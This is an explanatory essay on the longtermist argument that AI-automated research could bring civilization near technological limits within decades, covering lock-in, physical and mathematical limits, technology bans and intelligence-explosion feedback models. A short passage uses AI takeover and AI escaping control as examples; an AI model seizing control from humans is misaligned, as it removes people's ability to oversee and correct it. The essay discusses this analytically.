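# Rapid approach to technological maturity as a reason the coming decades are decisive

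## The argument in outline

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal, perhaps more than all their other effects. Longtermists look for moments when a choice could still make a difference thousands or millions of years later. Several longtermist writers, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, have explored the idea that such a moment may come soon. On this reasoning, AI that can do scientific research could bring civilization close to the limits of possible technology within years or decades. Little would then remain to invent, so no new technology like gunpowder or the printing press would unseat whoever holds power or spread a rival creed. The arrangements in place at that point might therefore last for most of the future.

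Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The important capabilities that technology can provide have a limit.
2. Once AI automates research, civilization could come near that limit within years or decades.
3. Near the limit, invention stops upsetting the distribution of power and the values that prevail.
4. The values and institutions in place on arrival can then persist for a very long time, perhaps as long as civilization does.
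5. Which values and institutions those will be is still open, and people alive now can influence it.

If all five hold, the decades around the automation of research are a *decisive period*, meaning they settle an unusually large share of the uncertainty about the long-run future.

Evidence from physics and economics could refute the claim that technology has a limit or the claim that we will approach it quickly. Capabilities might keep growing forever, or slow experiments might hold research back for centuries. The claim about invention and upheaval is closer to being true by definition, since no important invention can topple anyone if nothing important remains to invent. But the argument depends on this claim holding near the limit as well as at it. It also depends on new technology having caused a good part of past upheaval, which can be established only with historical evidence.

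The persistence premise is a claim about feasibility. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) say that *AGI and Lock-in* mostly argues for what AI would make possible and only briefly discusses whether anyone would want it. Estimating how likely people are to try therefore requires other evidence. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, thinks such attempts are fairly likely because rulers and movements have so often tried to entrench themselves. The last premise is empirical too, but anyone who hopes to improve the outcome also needs a view about what would be better.

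None of this establishes when the transition will happen. People who expect a very sudden technological transition usually also expect it soon, but Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, pointed out that the two beliefs are logically distinct. Older forecasts do not inspire confidence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a machine far surpassing any human intellect would probably arrive before 2000. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a technological "singularity" around 2045. Bostrom remarked that the expected date had receded by roughly one year per year.

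Recent forecasts are probabilistic and give earlier dates. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a 2025 summary of the paper on path-dependence, MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research) starts within ten years at over one in three. The claim that the decisive decades are the coming ones depends on estimates like this. If AI first automated research in 2300, the rest of the argument could still be sound, but the decisive period would fall in the lifetimes of people not yet born.

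### Technological maturity

Engineers call a technology mature once long use has removed most of its early faults and it improves only in small steps. The QWERTY keyboard is mature in this sense, and so was the sailing ship in the mid-nineteenth century, shortly before steam replaced it. Bostrom and the others use *technological maturity* to describe a whole civilization, one that has no such replacements left to develop.

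An early version of the idea appears in Bostrom (2003), a paper on whether people might be living in a computer simulation. Bostrom describes a "mature stage of technological development" at which humankind has most of the capabilities that one can currently show to be consistent with physical law and with limits on materials and energy. The paper makes no assumption about whether this stage is decades or hundreds of thousands of years away. The definition is also fairly undemanding, since a civilization could have most of what is *already known* to be possible and still have large surprises ahead.

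Later definitions are more demanding. Finnveden and colleagues, who cite a 2013 paper by Bostrom for the term, mean the point at which all major technologies have been invented, and MacAskill writes of a society that has discovered essentially everything it could discover. The argument requires a definition close to these, because an unforeseen invention can destabilize a government just as a foreseen one can, but it does not require that every minor invention has been made. A workable definition is that a civilization is technologically mature when it has nearly all the important capabilities that physics and its resources allow.

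How much technological maturity covers depends on what counts as technology. Bostrom uses the word for all the useful information that a culture can pass on, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count as well as tractors. On this broad reading, maturity rules out more kinds of upheaval, since new ways of organizing an army or a state are inventions too. It may also take longer to reach, because a constitution can't be tested quickly in a laboratory as an alloy can.

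The definition also doesn't cover how a civilization uses its capabilities. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all. Two mature civilizations could both be able to cure every disease and surveil every citizen, but only one might choose to surveil its citizens. This makes the fifth premise possible, since societies at the same limit of capabilities can still be very different.

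### Lock-in, and what it means to settle the future

The literature uses the term *lock-in* for the idea that something could become fixed. Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out, and much less uncertainty afterward, with far fewer outcomes keeping more than a trivial probability. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition. The departure of many independent groups into space in different directions would be another, if it made global coordination permanently impossible.

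Finnveden and colleagues define uncertainty from the standpoint of an imagined observer rather than any particular person. This observer has watched millions of civilizations like this one and knows how they tend to go, but still has to treat the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as random. A feature is locked in when this observer could predict it.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) offered a simpler definition, on which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change and which options they have. That is hard to specify when, for example, a society has created beings designed to dislike certain changes, because it is unclear whether those beings are unable to change course or merely unwilling. MacAskill makes a similar point with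 the example of a small group that runs the world in one way for a million years. Its members could change their minds at any time, but they never do. If lock-in means that change is impossible, this world is not locked in, yet MacAskill regards such cases as among the central ones that the word should capture. The two-part definition easily covers them.

It has its own drawbacks. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and is still willing to listen. It also counts events after which much keeps changing. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China to become the dominant power once superintelligent AI exists. The result could change what one should expect of the far future even if the winner's system of government later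 changed beyond recognition.

Because "notable" and "much smaller" are matters of degree, MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

MacAskill has also put a number on how decisive this century is: the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. If V is the value of the future and C is everything that happens this century, then

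Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C]).

E[Var(V | C)] is the average variance remaining after the century. Var(E[V | C]) is the variance resolved during the century, which MacAskill puts at about a third of the total. Removing a third of the variance lowers the standard deviation by only about 18 percent, but it is a large share for one century. If a civilization lasts a million years, an even split across its ten thousand centuries would give each one 0.01 percent. A third is roughly 3,000 times that, and if the true figure is ten times smaller, it is still roughly 300 times an even share.

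The number is a personal judgment, and it covers every way this century might determine the rest of history, including some that have little to do with technological maturity. It also doesn't measure how much people can influence the outcome. If a coin toss in 2040 determined the rest of history, this century would be decisive, but nobody could do anything about it. The fifth premise therefore has to claim both that the outcome is open and that people can affect it.

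### Where the argument came from

Bostrom supplied most of the early parts of the argument. *The Future of Humanity*, which circulated in draft in 2007, contains the technological completion conjecture, roughly the claim that all important basic capabilities that are possible will eventually be developed unless research effectively stops. Bostrom adds that what follows may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and cultures that receive them, people's choices and luck. Near the end, Bostrom suggests that this century or the next few could be a critical phase for humanity's survival. If dangerous technologies are going to destroy civilization, they will probably have done so by the time most of them exist, and a civilization that survives them could expect to last a very long time. Bostrom says little there about whose values would survive with it.

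Karnofsky gave the argument its short timetable in 2021. According to *The "most important century" blog post series*, the world economy cannot keep growing at its present pace for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not contain enough atoms. Growth has sped up before, and if AI that automates scientific and technological work speeds it up again, civilization could reach the limits of what is possible within this century. In the introduction to *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky argues that this century may bring the last chance to shape the transition to a world in which humans are no longer the main force, and that whatever replaces them may build stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

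In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called the discussion of lock-in underdeveloped and asked what would be left of the argument without it. He answered that the handover from humans to something very unlike them would still happen only once. Another reply is that the far future might be frozen by governments, ruled by competition with predictable winners, or truly unpredictable. If all three are possible now and what happens this century determines which one we get, then the century matters a great deal even if the result is unpredictability. That seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because an unpredictable future would have room for many later turning points, and present choices about particular values could still have no lasting effect.

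MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gave a chapter to the likelihood of values becoming locked in, and Finnveden and colleagues then worked out whether it could be done at all. They set their own view against four rivals:

- Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years.
- Darwinian competition drives all intelligent life toward maximal reproduction.
- Moral reflection reliably leads everyone to the same goal.
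- The future never becomes predictable at all.

If any of the first three possibilities is true, present choices can do little to change the eventual outcome, and the fifth premise fails. The fourth denies persistence. Finnveden and colleagues defend a fifth possibility, that civilization can stabilize in many different forms and that early events determine which. They allow that most paths might still lead to one of the first three endings.

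Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, brought the parts of the argument together in 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. MacAskill then considered what such decisions might lock in, and listed the approach to technological maturity among the reasons disruption could fade. In his account, change slows well before maturity is reached, as fewer possible inventions remain.

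### Why the argument is not about danger

This argument does not depend on a catastrophe, unlike most arguments for taking AI seriously, which concern AI systems escaping control or somebody using them to make a plague. If engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its owners intend, and nobody died, research would still accelerate until nothing was left to invent. Persistence would become more plausible, because the stable institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe depend on AI that faithfully pursues whatever goal its makers gave it.

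Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, starts from a case where superintelligence is safe and well governed. Bostrom writes that human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at technological maturity. Somebody would then have to decide what it should become, a choice that safety engineering does not settle. Karnofsky, in *The Most Important Century*, finds it very unclear whether the transition would be good or bad, and argues that this century matters because the transition could go many ways. MacAskill estimates that most of the uncertainty this century settles comes from sources other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

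To the objection that extinction is special because only its effects are sure to last, MacAskill answers that extinction might not leave this part of the cosmos empty. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, there would be about an even chance that aliens would settle the region. That leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that it would stay empty, so if the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75 percent less than it first appears. These probabilities are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, so the exact figure is unreliable.

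The example of AI takeover supports the point without any such guesses. AI that seized control would probably build its own civilization, so some civilization would fill the future with or without a takeover. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be a lasting disaster already believes that events this century can determine which civilization fills the future, and that some would be predictably worse than others. It is then hard to rule out in advance that the same is true of two human societies with different values.

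## Whether technology has an upper limit

The first premise is that the important capabilities technology can provide have a limit. The closest idea in the literature is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease," civilization will eventually have "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology."

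"Possible" means consistent with physical law and the materials available. Bostrom doesn't define "important" or "basic", but the conjecture makes most sense if a basic capability is something people can do, like crossing an ocean by air, rather than a particular machine for doing it, like an airship. "Important" excludes minor improvements, such as a slightly better can opener. For an argument about lasting arrangements, the natural test of importance is whether a capability could change who holds power or which values prevail. The conjecture sets no timeline and applies only if research does not "effectively cease", which covers more than a total stop. If civilization collapsed, research would have effectively ceased even if a few survivors went on tinkering with radios.

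People sometimes drop the conjecture's qualifiers. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* extends it to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, which is a much stronger claim and easier to refute.

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. The way you pour determines where the first piles form, but if you keep pouring, the sand fills the whole box. Funding decisions likewise affect which capabilities come early. Neglected ones arrive later, either because somebody finds an indirect route or because better instruments and theory make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom sees two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might never develop something they could have, even though research in general continued.

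The analogy assumes that the number of important capabilities is finite, since Bostrom's box is large but finite, whereas the conjecture itself doesn't include this assumption. If there were infinitely many important capabilities, each might still arrive eventually, but there would never be a time when all of them had arrived, just as counting eventually reaches any given whole number but never reaches them all. The conjecture could therefore be true in a world that never becomes technologically mature, so the first premise needs separate support.

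### Machines and capabilities

An obvious objection is that inventors could never work through all the possible machines. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg agrees in *Differential Technology Development*. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of components, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. For example, with 100 kinds of part to choose from, there are 100^36, or 10^72, ways to fill the places in a 36-part machine, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Intelligent life also has finite resources, because the expansion of the universe limits how much of it anyone can reach, and probably finite time, because protons are likely to decay.

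Sandberg nevertheless finds the objection uninteresting. He cares about whether an advanced civilization has all the significant capabilities, or could get a missing one if somebody needed or wanted it. Most of those 10^72 machines would do nothing, and most of the rest would do what another machine already does.

Sandberg gives examples of capabilities that arrived long after somebody imagined them. Leonardo da Vinci envisioned flight with an airscrew, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, though the tools of Babbage's day would probably have sufficed. These examples are fairly weak evidence that possible capabilities eventually arrive, because we can't distinguish one that will never arrive from one that is late, so the list can't include failures.

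Counting capabilities that a civilization merely could develop also creates a problem for the larger argument. Suppose a government could develop a weapon within a year but hasn't done so. By Sandberg's standard, the capability already counts, yet rebels who secretly spent that year building the weapon could still surprise the government. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power only if those in power knew roughly what the undeveloped devices could do and could match them in time.

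### What a physical limit looks like

In the 1850s, a letter from London to New York and its reply took about three weeks by steamship. A fast transatlantic cable now carries a signal both ways in about 59 milliseconds, roughly 30 million times faster. Light in a vacuum, which no signal can outrun, would take about 37 milliseconds to cover the round trip of 11,140 kilometers, so future engineers can improve on the cable by a factor of at most 1.6.

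Heat engines are nearly as far along. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T_h and gives off waste heat at T_c can turn at most 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work, a limit that goes back to the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 converted about 0.5 percent, and the best gas-fired power stations now convert about 64 percent. Their gas enters the turbine at around 1,870 kelvin, so with surroundings at 300 kelvin the Carnot limit is 1 − 300/1,870, or 84 percent. Efficiency has risen about 130-fold in three centuries, and at that turbine temperature it can rise by at most another factor of 1.3. Fuel cells are not heat engines, so the Carnot limit doesn't apply to them, but conservation of energy still limits them, like every other energy converter, to 100 percent.

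Computing has much further to go. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's B200, a chip for training and running AI, draws about 1,000 watts and performs roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 4.4 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits (a rough guess), the Landauer minimum is 2.9 × 10^−18 joules per operation, and the chip uses about 150,000 times that. Closing the gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency.

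Computers could become more efficient even after reaching Landauer's bound, because it applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing anything. Such a computer would still face other limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter, however it is arranged, can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, some 10^35 times what the B200 does. How capable AI could become is a separate question.

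Each of these limits applies to a single quantity, and a limit on speed or efficiency doesn't show that the list of important capabilities ends. A more general reason to think it does is that, as Bostrom notes, any finite part of the universe may allow only finitely many configurations, or at least finitely many that anyone could tell apart. If so, a civilization with finite resources can build only finitely many different machines, and those machines can provide only finitely many capabilities. But the 36-part machines show that a finite limit can be too far away to ever affect anyone, so the argument needs the improvements that matter to run out much earlier.

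### A limit that mathematicians have proved

Improvement has a known limit in one important case, the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Computers do this constantly, and the obvious method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A computer can divide a large table into four blocks, use Strassen's method on the blocks, and repeat the process inside each block. This takes about n^2.81 multiplications, because the logarithm of 7 to base 2 is about 2.81. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the *exponent* of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n^2 entries.

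By 2026, decades of refinements had lowered the best known figure to 2.371177 (Pass 2026, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*). That October, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 2.25 is achievable. On November 24, it published another showing that no lower figure is achievable.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines how the second proof works. Suppose some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin. Using it repeatedly would shrink a certain kind of network, which checks whether the words in a list are all different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate result shows is possible, so there is no such method. This is much stronger than a long record of failed attempts, because it rules out methods that nobody has thought of yet.

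For tables with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 reduces the work by a factor of about 5. An exponent of 2 would have reduced it by a further factor of about 32, but this is now known to be impossible.

Computers are far from this limit. OpenAI's October proof didn't construct an algorithm. Pass then found an explicit one with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4, but describes its hidden constants as "enormous", so it would be useless on any table that a real machine could hold. Maier expects no change to practical computing. Engineers could keep improving the constant factors, which are what users notice, for a long time.

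Experts had also been wrong about where the limit was. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson had doubted them, but never expected proving that it was above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

On the same day, OpenAI settled how many simple operations the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, requires. The standard method had needed about N log N operations for N data points since the 1960s. The true minimum is about N times the square root of log N, which for a billion points is 5 or 6 times fewer, again ignoring constants. The standard method had looked like the limit because it had hardly improved in sixty years. This case counts against treating a technology's stagnation as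 evidence that civilization has nearly finished developing it.

### Whether ideas can run out

Some economists doubt that ideas can run out. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) treats invention as something like plant breeding, in which new ideas come from crossing old ones. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. If inventors start with 100 ideas, try every pair once, and get something new from one pair in a hundred, they have about 150 ideas after the first round and about 212, 324, 624 and 2,044 after the next four. In Weitzman's model, ideas eventually become so abundant that growth depends on how much work people can put into developing them.

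Counting combinations has the same weakness as counting machines, because a million new ideas are worth little if none is better than what people already have. Suppose each combination is a random draw whose quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the best draw matters. The expected quality of the best of N draws is then N/(N + 1). After 100 draws this is about 0.99, and all further draws would add less than 0.01.

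If quality has no maximum but better ideas are exponentially rarer, the expected quality of the best of N ideas grows roughly with the logarithm of N, which has no upper limit. Charles Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that such a distribution can sustain exponential growth. With n ingredients there are 2^n possible recipes. The logarithm of that number is proportional to n, so the best recipe improves as fast as the stock of ingredients grows.

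Whether recombination can keep producing improvements therefore depends on whether quality has a maximum. Signal speed and engine efficiency clearly have one, but nobody knows whether persuasion or military strategy does.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that knowledge has a maximum. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can bring about anything the laws of nature don't forbid, provided they know how. This is close to the completion conjecture, but Deutsch also thinks that solving a problem always reveals new and better problems, so people are always near the beginning of what there is to know. He adds that they can't predict what they will learn, since anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it.

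Deutsch may well be right that explanations never run out, and mathematicians could go on proving theorems forever. But the first premise concerns capabilities, and a civilization could make endless discoveries about prime numbers without gaining the power to bring down a government. Deutsch could reply that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be useful. The theory of prime numbers, for example, was thought useless before it became a basis of modern cryptography. That seems a fair reply, but it only shows that a mature civilization might never be certain it had reached the limit.

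New physics might show that more is possible than we now think. No physicist in 1890 could have known that nuclear energy was possible. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10^7 joules, while fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10^13, nearly three million times as much. Another discovery of that size could upset any balance of power. But the physics that explains fission also limits how much more energy a future discovery could get from a kilogram of fuel. By E = mc^2, a kilogram of anything is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, about 1,100 times what fission releases.

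The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that any undiscovered particles or forces must have almost no effect on everyday matter, or experiments would have found them. If Carroll is right, most future surprises will come from unfamiliar arrangements of familiar matter, as in biology and computing, and many of those arrangements remain unexplored.

Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physics and computer simulation to study machines that nobody can build yet. This method can identify more possible capabilities, but it can't show that all of them have been found. Proofs of a limit, like those for matrix multiplication, are rare, and for most technologies it is unclear what such a proof would look like.

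### Rapid innovation as a brief phase

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the present pace of innovation can't last. In the 2009 blog post *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson suggested that our distant descendants would find our era's rapid growth and discovery quite foreign. On this view, fast innovation is a short episode between two very long ages of slow change.

Hanson supports this with a calculation, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, that puts figures on the point about atoms that Karnofsky also makes. The world economy doubles about every 15 years. Ten thousand more years at that rate would mean 667 doublings, or growth by a factor of 10^200. With only about 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, each atom would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's. Growth would reach a factor of 10^70, or one present-day world economy per atom, after only about 3,500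 years.

The weak point of this argument is that economies produce value, which people don't measure in atoms. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *This Can't Go On* reported that nearly everyone they had talked to found several world economies per atom unrealistic. The only clear exception was the economist Bryan Caplan. The commenter added that a shared intuition doesn't establish a physical limit, and had no firm view on how much wellbeing digital minds could get from a given number of atoms. Hanson is more careful in a passage from *The Age of Em* that appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, where he applies the limit to gains in value for minds with a psychology like ours.

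The calculation implies that growth at today's rate will very likely end within several thousand years. It is much weaker evidence that invention will end, because an economy that had stopped growing could still produce a new weapon or a new religion.

### How close to the limit is close enough

The argument doesn't depend on reaching the last possible invention. If K inventions remain that could overturn the prevailing order, and each has an independent chance p of doing so, the order survives all of them with probability (1 − p)^K. If p is 5 percent, the order has about a 60 percent chance of surviving 10 such inventions and a 0.6 percent chance of surviving 100.

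Only disruptive inventions count toward K. A civilization could keep making discoveries in music or pure mathematics forever and still be stable, which considerably weakens Deutsch's objection. This also fits MacAskill's expectation that change slows well before technological maturity.

On the other hand, time doesn't appear in the formula, so a slowdown alone doesn't help in the very long run. If one disruptive invention arrived every 10,000 years, a regime would probably face none in its first thousand years but about 100 over a million years. Slow but endless disruption would therefore support only the weaker conclusion that the decades around the automation of research settle the next few thousand years. That would still be enormously important by ordinary standards, but a few thousand years isn't most of the future.

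For an order to be permanent, the rate of disruptive inventions has to fall quickly enough that their total stays small. Suppose they arrive once a decade at first, and the rate halves every century. Only about 14 more would ever arrive, and if each had a 5 percent chance of overturning the order, it would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all. If the rate fell more slowly, in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, the total would grow without limit. No one has data that could distinguish these two cases.

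Inventions that are possible but permanently out of reach wouldn't count toward K either. Bostrom considers whether difficulty could halt technology not far above the present level. A permanent halt, rather than a delay caused by a long series of hard steps, would require systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. The barrier would also have to block every route at once, through biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, which Bostrom finds unlikely. A much higher barrier that blocked only the last and hardest inventions is more plausible. It would make the completion conjecture false but wouldn't weaken the argument for lasting arrangements.

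### Stopping on purpose

People might also decide to stop developing technology. Sandberg surveys past attempts to ban or restrict technologies, many of which worked poorly. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep advanced encryption from spreading, which was difficult because code is easy to copy and the internet was growing. When the US restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, private donors and individual states funded it instead.

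Other restrictions have held up better. A 1995 international protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them seems low. Treaties and political pressure have kept nuclear and chemical weapons much rarer than they could be. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because hardly anybody wanted it. The famous older cases are doubtful. For example, there is little evidence that the three-century Ottoman ban on printing often mentioned in histories was comprehensive.

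Sandberg concludes that bans are more likely to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. AI research meets the first condition, because training the most capable systems takes huge data centers that are hard to hide, but the incentives to pursue it are very strong and several governments would have to agree to a ban.

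None of the bans in the survey was completely effective. They affected open research and commerce more than the technologies themselves, because scientists and companies need funding and mostly obey the law, while smugglers are already breaking it.

A leaky ban can't keep a civilization below the limit permanently, though it may be good enough for many other purposes. Bostrom points out that the refusal would have to be global and permanent, with every country and underground movement prevented from carrying on for tens of thousands of years or longer. Suppose a worldwide ban had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, far better than the record in Sandberg's survey. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000.

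Bostrom adds that enforcement on this scale might require worldwide surveillance or control over people's motives, either of which would itself transform human life. An authority that could enforce such a ban for tens of thousands of years would have to be extremely stable, so setting one up would itself be a lock-in event. This makes permanent refusal a poor way to keep the future open. A ban that lasts for decades or centuries is much easier to imagine. It would change when people reach the limit, and perhaps which inventions come first, but not the limit itself.

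## How AI research could speed itself up

The second premise is that civilization will come near the limits of technology within decades. Human researchers alone would be unlikely to achieve this, because their total effort grows by only about 4 percent a year, doubling about every 18 years. The case for a faster approach is that AI will do most of the research, and that improving AI is one of the first kinds of research it will take over.

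In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

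Good's argument gives a reason to think AI could keep improving without human help, but it doesn't show the improvements would come quickly. Each machine might design a successor that is only slightly better, and each gain might be smaller than the last. The outcome depends on how much one round of improvement helps with the next, how long a round takes, and how much room for improvement remains.

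### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide Good's loop into three. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the robots and factories that make more chips. Their measure of the room for growth is *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

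| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 to 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make enough new chips | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth, and another 10^9 times with all the Sun's energy |

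They expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip design, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own work to use as training data. Chip designers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so it is harder to collect as training data. Chip production also requires capable robots, which have been slow to develop.

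A loop accelerates if each equal step in capability takes less time than the one before. Because the later loops would add to the earlier ones, Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together and 90 percent for all three loops. These estimates exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles.

The software figure is the least certain. They suppose that training the first AI as capable as a top human expert takes 10^29 operations. A human brain does about 10^24 while learning, so matching its efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. They guess that algorithms could eventually become ten million times more efficient than the brain.

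The chip figures have a firmer basis in physics. Six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is roughly the distance to Landauer's bound, though the current way of making chips probably allows only two. The extra nine orders of magnitude from space are easy to check, since the Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light.

Altogether, effective compute could grow 10^23-fold with energy captured on Earth, or 10^32-fold with the Sun's whole output. AI's capabilities would not grow in proportion, because in recent years it has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute to produce one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2020 and 2023. If that held, software could provide about four more such jumps, chip technology two, and chip production between two and five.

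In 2014, Bostrom described a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues think this is very unlikely, mainly because computation is limited and a new model takes months to train. In one of their scenarios, a burst of software progress fades after a thousandfold gain and is followed by a slower expansion driven by chips and factories. They still think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years.

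### The growth equation

Economists often model such loops with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. If r is 0, A grows by the same amount every year, and if r is negative, the yearly gains shrink.

For any r, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

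- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 75 years.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes a year, so growth is exponential and the same improvement takes 10 years.
- If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last, and the improvement takes 3.3 years.

In the last case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years, so A would become infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the equation could describe the growth well until something stopped it.

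Nobody can measure r directly, because there is no agreed scale of intelligence. Economists avoid the problem by letting A stand for efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a given amount of computation can support. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how r then follows from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents the *stepping-on-toes effect*, in which doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output, partly because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β represents the *fishing-out effect*, in which ideas become harder to find as more are found.

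If AI does the research on a fixed amount of computation C, then L equals C times A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives r = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the work.

Empirical studies usually estimate the ratio λ/β, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. For AI software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This ratio differs from r, but the two are above 1 in the same cases. If λ is 0.6, for example, a ratio of 1.2 makes β 0.5 and r 1.1, so each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last. With the same λ, each doubling would take almost twice as long as the last at the bottom of the range, and about a quarter less time at the top. The central estimate is only slightly above the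 threshold for acceleration, so even odds of acceleration seem about right.

### Why growth need not run to infinity

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. In the standard equation, any r above 1 leads to a singularity. But if dA/dt equals A log A, A eventually overtakes every exponential curve and is still finite at every date. Only a narrow family of equations behaves like this. Ord's more important point is that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, when in fact it comes in steps.

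A company has to finish a new model before that model can help design its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*. Suppose that A starts at 1 and each generation adds A^2 to it. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after exactly one generation. If A grows in steps instead, it is only 2 after one generation, and then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10^13. It never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

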